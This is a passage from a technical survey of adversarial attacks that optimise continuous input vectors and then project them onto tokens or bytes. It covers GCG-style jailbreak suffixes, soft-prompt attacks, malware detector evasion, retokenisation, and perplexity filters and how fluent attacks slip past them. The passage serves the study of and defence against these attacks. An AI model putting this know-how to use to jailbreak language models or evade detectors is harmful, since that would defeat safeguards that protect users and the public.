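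The attack adjusts a free vector for one position, tries the nearest tokens in order, and keeps the first that reproduces the hidden state. It recovered 66.9 per cent of texts exactly with up to 1,000 gradient steps and 2,000 candidates per token, and 97.5 per cent with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. Some vectors reached a very low loss, but the nearest token was still wrong. SIPIT, which Nikolaou and colleagues published with their proof, tests a real token after every gradient step and rules out each wrong one. It recovered all 100 texts in the comparison and was at least 27 times faster.

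### Small steps round back to the same symbol

The Voronoi cell of a row in an embedding table is the region of vectors that are closer to that row than to any other. A vector that starts on a row must leave that row's cell before rounding gives a different symbol. If two rows have the same length and their cosine similarity is *c*, half the distance between them is √((1 − *c*)/2) times that length.

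In *LLaCO*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the embedding tables of eight language models and found that the average similarity between a token and its nearest neighbour ranged from 0.23 to 0.49. With these averages, the formula implies that a typical vector has to move by at least 50 to 62 per cent of its length before it rounds to another token, even if it moves straight towards its nearest neighbour. A pixel value needs to move by only about 0.2 per cent of its range to round to the next value.

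*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) describes a method for writing text under constraints, such as avoiding toxic language. Each step moves the vectors for the whole text, adds random noise, and rounds every vector to its nearest row. If the step is too small, rounding returns the same text, but the text also stops changing when the search has found a solution. To tell the two cases apart, Kumar and colleagues gradually raise the step size over 40 further steps, and stop only if the text still does not change. They kept the rounding because most of the solutions in early trials without it were garbled text.

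Wen and colleagues warn that methods that round after every step can stagnate when the neighbouring rows are far away, unless the step size is tuned carefully. PEZ avoids this by keeping a continuous copy of each vector. The idea comes from research on networks whose weights can take only a few values. Researchers there also rounded after each step at first, and got more accurate networks once they kept a continuous copy of the weights.

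### Few symbols lie in the wanted direction

A free vector can move exactly in the direction the gradient gives, but a symbol can do so only if its embedding row happens to lie in that direction. How closely the best row matches depends on the number of symbols and dimensions. We can estimate the match by treating the rows as if they pointed in random directions.

The cosine between a random direction and the wanted one averages zero. In *D* dimensions, the *D* coordinates of a unit vector have squares that add up to 1, so each square averages 1/*D* and the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√*D*. When *D* is large, the cosines follow a bell curve closely, and the best of *N* rows has a cosine of about

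*m*_N / √*D*

where *m*_N is the average maximum of *N* draws from the standard bell curve. Jia and colleagues compute *m*_N as 4.44 for a table of about 130,000 tokens, and the value for 128,000 is almost the same. With 4,096 dimensions, the best cosine is about 4.44/64, or 0.07. The textbook approximation √(2 ln *N*) gives 4.85 instead of 4.44, which is a little too high.

The bell curve is inaccurate with only 8 dimensions. For 256 bytes, it puts the best cosine at almost exactly 1, a perfect match. The exact density of the cosine *t* is proportional to (1 − *t*²)^((*D* − 3)/2), which is (1 − *t*²)^2.5 here. With this density, the median of the best cosine among 256 rows is 0.83, a value that a single row exceeds with a probability of about 0.0027. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) covers a related problem, the smallest and largest angles among all pairs of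 random vectors.

| | 256 bytes, 8 dimensions | 128,000 tokens, 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Best cosine with the wanted direction | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Angle | 34° | 86° |
| Sideways distance per unit forward | 0.67 | 14 |

A larger vocabulary would hardly help. A random embedding table with 4,096 dimensions would need more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ rows to contain a token with a cosine of 0.83 to a given vector.

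Sideways movement matters because losses curve. Suppose a loss curves upwards equally in every direction, with strength *h*, and let *v* be its gradient. A swap that moves the vector a distance *l*, at a cosine of *q* with the wanted direction, changes the loss by

−‖*v*‖*ql* + *hl*²/2

The swap lowers the loss only if ‖*v*‖ is greater than *hl*/(2*q*). For swaps of the same length, the gradient must therefore be about 12 times as steep for the best token as for the best byte. A swap also subtracts the current row, which lowers both cosines, but by roughly the same factor. A free vector has *q* = 1 and can have any length *l*.

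The value of 0.07 also determines how far a vector can drift before it rounds to something else. If the rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, a vector that has moved a distance *t* from row *m*ₐ in the direction *g* is closer to row *m*_b once *t*(*g* · *m*_b − *g* · *m*ₐ) exceeds 1. The best token has *g* · *m*_b = 0.07, and *g* · *m*ₐ is zero on average, so *t* has to be about 14. Jia and colleagues tested this on a real table of 130,068 tokens by adding random noise to the vectors. Half of the tokens were still the closest in direction to their own noisy vectors when the noise was 14.2 times as long as the original vector, compared with 14.4 in the calculation with random rows.

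So random rows are a good model of how a real table responds to random noise. But a gradient comes from a network trained on real tokens, so it may line up with some of their rows better than random noise would. The experiment does not test whether this happens.

### How real tables differ from random ones

Most pairs of token vectors in a real embedding matrix are nearly at right angles, as they would be in a random one, but a token's nearest neighbours are much closer than they would be in a random matrix. The table shows four of the eight models that Jia and colleagues measured.

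| Table | Pairs with a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1 | Average cosine with the nearest neighbour | Average number of tokens with a cosine above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 4,096 dimensions | almost 100% | 0.07 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.9% | 0.23 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 99.9% | 0.34 | 1.8 |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 94.8% | 0.43 | 5.0 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 98.8% | 0.49 | 12.3 |

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, reports that many of the close neighbours are variants of one word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". A short step therefore often leads to a symbol with nearly the same meaning, and that swap probably does little for an attacker. These neighbourhoods are also similar across models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) approximates each token's vector by a weighted sum of its nearest neighbours, and finds that most tokens have very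 similar weights in different models.

Some tables are far from random. Guha computed the average cosine between tokens plus two standard deviations for dozens of open models. The result was below 0.1 for one group of models and above 0.2 for the rest. It was 0.06 for DeepSeek R1, 0.09 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.40 for Gemma 2 9B and almost 1 for Gemma 7B. Nearly all the models with high values use the same table to read tokens and to score possible next tokens, though a few models break this pattern.

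A component shared by all the rows raises their cosines but gives an attacker no more useful directions, because it cancels when a swap subtracts one row from another. Jia and colleagues show that a shared component which gives the rows an average cosine of *ρ*, with the rest of each row random, multiplies the noise needed to change the nearest token by √(1 − *ρ*). With *ρ* = 0.75, half as much noise is enough.

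Rows also differ in length. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have much shorter vectors than rare ones, and rounding by distance favours short vectors. Suppose a rare token has a vector of length 2 and a common one has a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. If an attack shrinks the rare token's vector to a length below 0.75 without changing its direction, rounding picks the common token. In the hidden-state experiments, frequent function words in crowded parts of the table accounted for most of the wrong tokens, while words that carry more content were almost always right.

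### Positions interact

So far, each position in the input has had its own best symbol. In a network that reads the whole input, the best symbol for one position depends on the others. Here is an invented loss for an input of two positions, each of which can hold a or b:

| | Second is a | Second is b |
|---|---|---|
| First is a | 1 | 0.5 |
| First is b | 0.5 | 2 |

An attack starts at the input aa. Changing either position alone to b would lower the loss to 0.5. If the attack changes both at once, it arrives at bb, where the loss is 2. From there, changing either position back would again give 0.5, so the attack changes both and returns to aa. It alternates between aa and bb forever and never tries ab or ba.

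Smaller steps do not necessarily help. Let *p* and *q* be the weights on b in the two positions, and suppose that the loss for a mixture is the weighted average of the four entries:

*L* = 1 − 0.5*p* − 0.5*q* + 2*pq*

The last term, the interaction, contributes nothing to either gradient at aa, where *p* and *q* are both zero. Gradient descent from aa raises both weights equally and stops at *p* = *q* = 0.25, with a loss of 0.875. Rounding returns the input to aa, with a loss of 1. The best vectors are the inputs ab and ba, so the relaxation gap is zero. The search gap is 0.5, the shortfall is 0.375, and the projection gap is the difference, 0.125. A little random noise would make the weights unequal and lead the search to ab or ba.

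This is only an illustration. Suciu and colleagues saw bytes cycle through the same values during an attack on malware detectors, but they did not explain the cycling this way.

Changing one position at a time would solve this puzzle, but it can miss changes that help only when made together, such as adding both negatives in a double negative.

Recovering text from hidden states is much easier, partly because it avoids this problem. GPT-2's hidden state at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so an attacker can identify the tokens from left to right, checking each one. Ten tokens then require at most about 500,000 tests, even without a gradient. If the attacker could check only the complete text, there would be about 10⁴⁷ possibilities. A jailbreak search is closer to checking only the complete text, since its loss is a single number that depends on the whole suffix.

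### A free vector can carry more than any symbol

A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 can carry at most 17 bits, because 17 bits are enough to number the whole vocabulary. A vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers can hold 32,768 bits. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much of this capacity a language model can use. They placed one free vector before a text and adjusted only that vector until the model predicted the text.

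Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce texts of up to 1,568 tokens from a single vector, with at least 99 per cent accuracy. Because the model can guess parts of an ordinary text without the vector, Kuratov and colleagues also tested random words, and a single vector was still enough for 792 tokens. Using more vectors allowed longer texts, and the smaller Llama 3.2 1B could reproduce 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors.

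These accuracies come from a test in which the model always sees the correct preceding tokens. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) let the model continue from its own output instead. For texts of 1,568 tokens, the average accuracy fell from 99.96 to 40 per cent, and the spread of the results suggests that most texts were either almost perfect or almost entirely wrong. The remaining errors tend to fall on the first or second token, after which the model is continuing a different text. Tarasov and colleagues therefore lengthened the text one token at a time and required perfect output at each stage. One vector then reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens exactly, so the stricter requirement hardly changes the estimate of how much text a vector can reproduce.

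No single token could match this. There are 128,256 possible tokens, so if the model always picks the most probable next token, a single input token can lead to at most 128,256 different outputs. Kuratov and colleagues drew their random words from a list of 100,000, which gives ten billion two-word sequences. Single tokens could produce at most about 0.001 per cent of these. For nearly every such target, the relaxation gap at one position is therefore large, and no search can reduce it.

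The vector does not hold the text in a form that the model can use for anything else. When Tarasov and colleagues put such a vector in front of multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell somewhat, even with the original text present. Performance collapsed almost completely on tasks where the model had to write its answer. They conclude that the vector steers the model towards one output without encoding the meaning of the text. They also found that equally good vectors for the same text can be far apart and almost at right angles, so the row nearest to one of these vectors is a poor guide to what that vector does.

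Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, show how weak the connection between a vector and its nearest token can be. They looked for vectors that would make GPT-2 perform a classification task and would also round to a text of their choosing. There were 62 such texts, taken from instructions for other tasks and from random sentences. The search started at the chosen text's own vectors and minimised

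task loss + 0.01 × (squared distance from the text's vectors) / (number of tokens)

The table compares the results with those of unconstrained vectors. The last column shows how many words the rounded vectors shared with the chosen text.

| Task | Accuracy, free vectors | Accuracy, vectors kept near an unrelated text | Overlap with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
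| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News stories by subject | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Questions by type of answer | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

One set of vectors that sorted film reviews into five classes rounded exactly to a line of code that keeps a number within a range. Vectors kept near a correct description of the task did no better than those kept near unrelated texts. Very short texts were harder to match, with an overlap below 60 per cent for texts of four tokens. The loss of accuracy shrank as the model grew, from 1.2 per cent with the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2 per cent with the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that a deep network can turn small differences in its input into large differences in its output, so vectors that round to the same token can produce many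 different behaviours.

This makes the problem of small steps worse than it first seemed. Most of the vectors ended in the cells they started in, yet they performed the task almost as well as vectors that were free to go anywhere. An attack that optimises free vectors can therefore reach a low loss while changing few or none of the symbols, and the gradient then does little to move the vectors further. A penalty for straying from the table, like the one Kreuk and colleagues tried on malware, may not be enough even when it works as intended, because these vectors were close to real tokens and still did something that the tokens do not do.

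The experiment does not rule out good tokens for these tasks. AutoPrompt found good tokens for classifying film reviews with another model, RoBERTa. Good tokens may be far from the vectors that gradient descent finds first.

### What better search can remove

An attack can avoid the problem with small steps entirely by keeping a continuous copy of the input, as PEZ does, or by testing real symbols. Search can also address interactions between positions, but it takes a lot of computation because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of positions. Search only partly solves the shortage of tokens in the wanted direction. Running the model on many candidates finds useful tokens that the gradient ranks badly, but sometimes no token at a position has the same effect as the free vector. Search cannot remove the limit on how much information a token can carry, which only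 a longer input can relax.

Published results suggest that the search gap is often large. PGD succeeded on more than twice as many prompts as GBDA, which also adjusts weights over the same tokens, so better tokens existed for many of the prompts on which GBDA failed. In *Claudini*, the search that started from the target itself reached a loss of 0.04 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Since a loss cannot be negative, the average relaxation gap there is at most 0.04, and nearly all of GCG's loss came from the search gap.

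The loss of any symbols that an attack finds puts an upper limit on the relaxation gap. Showing that the gap is large is much harder, because it requires a lower limit on the loss of every possible input. Mishra and colleagues proved that no prompt exactly reproduces the effect of altered hidden states, but a prompt could still reach a low loss, which is all an attacker needs. Counting arguments can give a lower limit in extreme cases such as long random texts, and trying every input can give one for inputs of one or two tokens. Llama 2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens, too many to try, so good suffixes may still exist when every known attack on a model fails.

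## Keeping the projected input valid

A low-loss string is useless to an attacker if the program no longer runs, the text no longer makes sense, or the model receives different tokens from the ones the search chose. Excluding such invalid strings cannot lower the minimum loss, so it can widen the relaxation gap but never shrink it.

### Four constraints

Pierazzi and colleagues describe an attack as a sequence of edits *T* to a real object *z*, and list four constraints that the attacker should specify:

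- Available transformations are the edits that the attacker can make. An attacker may be able to add code to a program, for example, but not remove any.
- Preserved semantics are what the object must still do or mean. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this by a set of tests on which the original and the altered object must agree.
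- Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the attack survives any clean-up before classification, such as the removal of unused code. Formally, every clean-up step *A* must leave the altered object as it is, so that *A*(*T*(*z*)) = *T*(*z*).

The last constraint, as formally stated, is stricter than an attacker needs, because an object changed by the clean-up may still fool the classifier.

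Pierazzi and colleagues apply the list to attacks from many fields. The table shows three of them: TextBugger, Kolosnjaji and colleagues' attack on MalConv, and Pierazzi and colleagues' own attack on an Android malware detector.

| | Text (TextBugger) | Bytes added to a file | Android apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available edits | change characters or words | add bytes at the end | add code from harmless apps |
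| Meaning or behaviour | similar-looking characters, similar words | the program ignores the bytes | the added code never runs |
| Plausibility | few edits, checked with readers | not considered | real code, and the app still starts |
| Clean-up | not considered | removing the bytes defeats the attack | meant to survive removal of unused code |
| Side effects | none | none | yes |

### Side effects

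A real edit often changes more features than the attacker wanted. The Android detector works from a list of yes-or-no features. To give an app one feature that is typical of harmless apps, the attacker adds a piece of code that has it. That code depends on other code, which brings features of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features and write them as *η*:

features of the altered object = *x* + *δ* + *η*

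Here *x* stands for the original features and *δ* for the intended change. The side effects do not follow the gradient, so they may help the attack or harm it.

In a made-up example, a detector adds up the weights of an app's features and reports malware if the total is above zero. A malicious app scores 1. Adding one piece of code gives it a feature with a weight of −1.5, but also two others with weights of 0.4 and 0.3, so the app still scores 0.2. Adding a different piece instead gives it a feature with a weight of −1.1 and another with a weight of −0.2, which lowers the score to −0.3. Going by the gradient, an attacker would choose the first piece because −1.5 is the lowest weight, even though only the second piece gets the app past the detector.

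Pierazzi and colleagues therefore estimated the side effects of each piece of code beforehand and chose pieces by their total effect. Every malicious app that their editing tools could process escaped detection. They also attacked a hardened version of the detector, which spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. This attack succeeded just as often, and the finished apps were similar in size and other statistics to those made for the ordinary detector. One piece of code can change many features at once, so the defence was weaker than the number of changed features had suggested.

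Labaca-Castro, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Realizable Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Malware*, measured how large these changes can be. On Android, single additions that each disguised at least 90 per cent of the malicious apps changed a median of 19 features, while an average app has about 50. On Windows, a single edit changed 27.7 per cent of a detector's features on average, and the attacker could not calculate the effect in advance. Edits can also damage the program. Adding a third edit to a successful two-edit sequence left 301 of about 1,000 files unable to run, compared with an average of 33 for the other sequences.

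An added byte affects only its own vector, so the table lists no side effects for it. Rounding can still introduce error, because the byte's vector may be far from the one that the gradient attack found.

### When a change to the features is enough

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack with a real object can succeed only if some permitted change to the features fools the classifier. Every valid object has a feature vector, so if no permitted vector can fool the classifier, no valid object can either. A proof that no permitted vector can fool a malware detector would therefore cover every real file the attacker could make.

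Their sufficient condition also requires that, for every permitted change to the features, some valid edit produces exactly that change. Images nearly meet this requirement because an attacker can set each pixel independently. Embeddings do not meet it because almost no embedding vectors correspond to a symbol.

An attack can succeed without meeting the sufficient condition. The attacker needs only one change that fools the classifier and that a valid edit can produce, which is why attacks on byte-level detectors succeed even though most vectors match no byte. The condition is also easier to meet if only the rows of the embedding table count as permitted vectors. An attacker can put any of the 256 bytes in any unused position of a file, so every combination of rows at those positions is available. With tokens, however, some combinations of rows correspond to no text.

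### Which bytes are free

A corollary covers attackers who can freely set only some of the features. They can search over just those features and still know that a matching edit exists. For a detector that reads bytes, those features are the vectors at the file's free positions, where changes do not affect how the program runs. Most of a program's bytes are not free, because changing one byte of an instruction can break the program.

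The number of free bytes matters less than where they are. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, first measured which parts of a file MalConv relies on. They used integrated gradients, a method that compares the file with a neutral baseline, here an empty file. If *x* is the file's vectors and *x*′ the baseline's, the contribution of the *i*-th number is

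(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

The integral averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the file, and the contributions add up to the difference between the file's score and the baseline's. Nearly all the points on this line are vectors that no file produces, so the explanation depends on how MalConv behaves on impossible inputs. A file of zeros would have been a poor baseline, because MalConv gave it a 20 per cent probability of being malicious.

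The headers at the start of the file contributed more to the score than the program's code. Windows files carry one of these headers for compatibility with the older system DOS, and modern Windows uses only two of its values. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues applied the line rule to 58 of the remaining bytes, and 52 of 60 malicious files escaped detection. Kolosnjaji and colleagues had a lower success rate with 10,000 bytes at the end of each file, though against a different version of MalConv.

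The attack is not robust to preprocessing. The original paper points out that an expert could replace the altered header with a normal one. The attack also depends on a weakness specific to MalConv. *Adversarial EXEmples*, by Demetrio and colleagues, repeated it and found that it had little effect on detectors with a different architecture.

*Adversarial EXEmples* also shows that a free position can be useful even where the gradient doesn't help. At one set of positions further into the file, MalConv's gradient was mostly zero, so the gradient attack could not improve the bytes. A genetic algorithm that used only the detector's scores found bytes there that evaded detection.

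Demetrio and colleagues depart from Pierazzi and colleagues' framework on two points. They do not require robustness to preprocessing, because a defender cannot clean up a kind of edit that nobody has discovered yet. This is reasonable only until defenders learn about the attack. They also argue that their edits need no side-effect term, because they preserve the program's behaviour by design. However, edits that preserve behaviour can still change features. Some of theirs move existing content further along the file, which changes the vectors at all the affected positions. Demetrio and colleagues themselves suggest that this helped the attacks, because the detectors had learned to associate certain content with certain positions.

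### Text for human readers

Text has no positions that an attack can change freely, because a reader sees every character. An attack on a text classifier must limit how much it changes and what kinds of change it makes, so that the correct label stays the same. HotFlip's rules for swapping words, for example, were so strict that they allowed few swaps.

Meaning is also harder to test than a program's behaviour. A malware author can run the altered program to see whether it still works, but researchers who attack text classifiers usually have to ask people to read the altered text. Misspellings are a convenient compromise because readers can often tell which word was intended, but a spell-checker placed before the classifier could remove many of them.

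### Tokens that change when written as text

A chatbot takes its input as text, so the attacker's program has to convert the tokens it chose into text. The chatbot's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, may then split that text into different tokens.

Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding. They start with single characters or bytes and join neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of merges. Suppose an invented list has these five merges, in this order:

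1. n + o → no
2. b + o → bo
3. d + y → dy
4. bo + dy → body
5. no + body → nobody

A search finds that the adjacent tokens "no" and "body" give a loss of 0.4. Written as text, they make "nobody". The tokeniser splits this into six letters, applies all five merges and ends with the single token "nobody", whose loss is 1.5. The loss therefore rises by 1.1 after the projection is complete, and every later token moves one position earlier. If the best pair that stays the same when converted to text and tokenised again has a loss of 0.6, an attacker who checks for this problem ends up only 0.2 above the original 0.4.

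The example follows one in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (Yan and Murawaki, 2025), where the same two tokens merge. The boundary between two tokens can also move. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) gives an abstract example in which "abc" and "def" come back as "abcd" and "ef". Some tokens never result from splitting any text, as *Anchored Sliding Window* (2026) notes.

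One round trip is enough to test a string of tokens. Let *E* split text into tokens and *D* write tokens as text, and suppose that *D*(*E*(*s*)) = *s* for every text *s*. Then some text produces the tokens *t* exactly when

*E*(*D*(*t*)) = *t*

If the equation holds, splitting the text *D*(*t*) produces *t*. Conversely, if splitting some text *s* produces *t*, then *D*(*t*) = *s*, so splitting *D*(*t*) gives *t* and the equation holds. This is the condition for robustness to preprocessing, where the clean-up step is the round trip from tokens to text and back.

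Yan and Murawaki measured how often the condition fails for text that language models write. They generated 1,000 samples of each length with three models, each in a different language. The table shows the percentage of samples in which at least one token changed.

| Tokens in the sample | Llama 2 7B, English | Swallow 7B, Japanese | Qwen 2.5 7B, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 8.7% |
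| 100 | 17.7% | 9.6% | 18.1% |
| 400 | 53.0% | 34.2% | 66.4% |

About 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of the tokens changed in most of these tests. If each token had an independent 0.2 per cent chance of changing, a 400-token text would contain a change 55 per cent of the time, and a 20-token suffix about 4 per cent of the time. The rate for optimised suffixes is probably higher, because the search combines tokens that rarely appear next to each other.

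Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, found even fewer changes in models' answers to arithmetic and mathematics problems. The round trip altered at most 5.2 per cent of answers and 0.08 per cent of tokens. But the tokens that do change can have a large effect on a model. In one experiment, they split about one token in 25 into two pieces without changing the text. This moved a training update 0.556 times as far as training on a different batch of examples did. A gradient computed for "no" and "body" may likewise be a poor guide to the effect of "nobody".

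Developers who train models on the models' own outputs have the same problem. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of a model that generates the tokens "H" and "AVING", which become "HAV" and "ING" when the decoded text is tokenized again, so the training applies to tokens the model never chose. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) solves this by keeping the original tokens and never retokenizing the decoded text. An attacker who can send only text cannot do this, because the service tokenizes the text itself.

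Retokenization is mostly a minor problem for attackers. According to *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), GCG discards candidates that change when they are decoded to text and tokenized again, unless all of them do. The attack in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* retokenizes the text before measuring its effect. This made no noticeable difference to the success rate, so enough good strings evidently survive retokenization.

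Small changes to the text itself do far more damage. With the invented merges, changing "nobody" to "nobpdy" turns one token into four: "no", "b", "p" and "dy". SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites SmoothLLM's published result that changing 10 per cent of the characters cuts GCG's success rate to below 1 per cent. The defence runs the model several times per prompt and makes answers to harmless prompts somewhat worse.

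### Filters for improbable text

Suffixes found by token search usually look like gibberish, and a filter can use this to detect them. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁))

If the model gives every token a probability of one in 50, the perplexity is 50. A filter that rejects prompts above a perplexity threshold enforces a form of plausibility without a human reader. Pratap and colleagues cite an earlier finding that nearly 90 per cent of GCG's strings have a perplexity above 1,000.

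Averaging over the whole prompt can hide a short suffix. If 180 tokens of ordinary text with a perplexity of 20 are followed by a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 5,000, the average of the logarithms is (180 × 3.00 + 20 × 8.52)/200, or about 3.55, so the whole prompt has a perplexity of only 35. A filter that scores short stretches separately would still find the suffix. *LatentBreak* (2025) tested such a filter with ten-token windows. It cut the success of GCG, GBDA and other suffix searches to nearly zero but was much less effective against fluent rewordings. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) found that whole-prompt filters are not enough when the added text is about as probable as ordinary instructions, and suggested that scoring only the added part would help somewhat.

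Pratap and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on jailbreaks written as ordinary prose, such as role-play, and it flagged none of 3,000 records. The study defined these jailbreaks partly by their ordinary perplexity, so a filter for improbable text could hardly have caught them. It also used only 100 different prompts, so many records must share a prompt. Random character changes, which work as a defense against GCG, made these jailbreaks more successful.

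Perplexity filters work well against the output of today's token searches, but they don't catch fluent attacks. To pass the filter, a token search must keep its text probable, which leaves far fewer strings to choose from, and the best of them may have a higher loss than the best string without this restriction.

### What has to keep working

Malware and jailbreak prompts both have a part that the attacker must preserve and a part that can be nonsense. The malicious program has to keep working, but the bytes added to it don't have to do anything. Similarly, the request in a jailbreak prompt has to remain clear to the model, but the suffix that GCG adds doesn't have to mean anything.

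Edits can break a program more easily than a language-model prompt. A program has a strict format, and a misplaced byte can prevent it from running, so malware authors need to know which bytes can be changed safely or test every altered file. A language model accepts any string of tokens, so it will still reply if text is added in the wrong place, though the reply may not address the request.

A malware author, however, has a clearer test of success than someone attacking a language model, since a file that passes the detector and still runs does everything the original did. A suffix that gets a language model to start its reply by agreeing may still produce a wrong or useless answer, and the attacker may not be able to tell.

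## What embedding-space attacks show about text prompts

In an embedding-space attack on a language model, the attacker optimises vectors and passes them directly to the model without projecting them onto tokens. These attacks succeed more easily than token searches, and researchers have drawn different conclusions about what that means for a chatbot that accepts only text.

### Attacks that stop at the vectors

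In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) attacked four open models of about 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral. They kept each harmful request as ordinary text, added a few free vectors (often called soft tokens), and adjusted only those vectors to make the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing to help. GCG minimises the same kind of loss but searches only over discrete tokens.

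With separate vectors for each request, every model complied with at least 99.4 per cent of the requests at some point during the search. This measure is generous because a single compliant reply counts as a success. In one set of tests, counting only the first reply that began as intended gave a success rate of 68.5 per cent, while counting all the replies gave 100 per cent. The researchers also treated any reply without a stock refusal phrase as compliant, so some successes may be useless answers. By the stricter count, Llama 2 was harder to attack than the other models, as it had been for GCG.

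Vectors optimised on half the requests worked on nearly all of the other half, again by the generous count of successes. The attack needed less computation than fine-tuning Llama 2 to remove its safety training and succeeded at least as often.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether the success of such attacks predicts that of text attacks. They used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B forget hazardous biology, and saved 65 versions of the model. They tried to recover the knowledge with five text attacks and six attacks that alter input vectors, hidden states or weights. In the best version from each method, accuracy on a biology test had fallen from 70 per cent to between 24 and 32 per cent. No text attack raised it above 39 per cent. The best of the other attacks raised it to between 36 and 71 per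 cent, depending on the method used to make the model forget.

Across the 65 versions, the success rates of embedding-space attacks and text attacks were correlated. Fine-tuning attacks were stronger still, and generally did better than the best text attack. An evaluator can use this correlation to rank models by how well they resist attack, but it doesn't provide a prompt that works against any of them.

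Researchers still use free vectors as a stress test. *Steerable by Design* (2026) presents MANCELLE-3B, a model built for reliable control. Each token supplies 15 vectors, and an attack that could change all 15 cut the model's concept score from 1.33 to 0.38. The attack was still improving after 64 steps.

Sometimes a successful attack reveals nothing about the model. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for vectors that would make Llama 2 write facts about invented authors. On average, they needed 2.95 vectors for a model trained on these facts, between 3.06 and 3.40 for models trained to forget them, and 3.07 for a model that had never seen them. A single vector could also make a model output 150 random characters, and ten vectors more than 400. In these cases the text came from the attacker, who had encoded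 it in the vectors.

Schwinn and colleagues had earlier used free vectors to recover facts a model had supposedly forgotten. Their target was only a general opening such as "Sure, the answer is", so the model still had to supply the answer. Chen and colleagues' objection therefore applies mainly to attacks whose target already contains the information.

### Who needs projection

Whether an attacker has to convert vectors back into symbols depends on what the target accepts:

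| Access | What the attacker can submit | Conversion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | any vectors, as well as changes to hidden states and weights | none |
| A server that accepts vectors | any vectors of the right shape | none |
| Image or audio input | pixels or sound samples | rounding to the nearest permitted level |
| Text only | text | vectors to tokens, then tokens to text |

An attacker who has a model's weights can use an embedding-space attack directly, without converting it to text. The attacker also has other options, such as fine-tuning the model. According to *TamperBench* (2026), cheaper methods are making such tampering more accessible, and the best open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones.

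An attacker who can only send vectors to a server has less control than someone running the model, because they cannot access its hidden states or weights. They also need gradients to optimise the vectors. If the server runs an open-weight model, such as those that vLLM serves, they can optimise the vectors on their own copy and submit the result.

Vectors optimised on a different model are unlikely to work. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain this with two networks that compute exactly the same function, except that the internal vectors of one are a rotated version of the other's. Any text that fools one network also fools the other. But suppose the attacker adds a vector to the internal state of the first network, in the direction that does the most harm, and then adds the same vector in the second. The effect shrinks by a factor of cos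 *θ*, where *θ* is the angle through which the rotation turned that direction. For a random rotation in *H* dimensions, the average size of this factor is about

√(2/(π*H*))

With 4,096 dimensions, about 1.2 per cent of the effect remains, and half of the time it points the wrong way.

Gupta and colleagues then optimised 80 free vectors on each of eight language models and tried them on other models with vectors of the same length. These vectors almost always failed, except between models whose internal vectors were already closely aligned. In contrast, text suffixes optimised on two models that read both images and text sometimes succeeded on every request to a third model, though they failed completely on other models.

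Image inputs give an attacker more freedom than text, but less than setting the vectors directly. In many models, an encoder turns a picture into vectors that enter the language model alongside the token vectors. These vectors need not match any row of the embedding table, and an attacker who chooses the pixels can partly control them. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, optimised pixels on four open models of this type and made them produce chosen toxic phrases in every test. They expected audio and other new inputs to bring further weaknesses.

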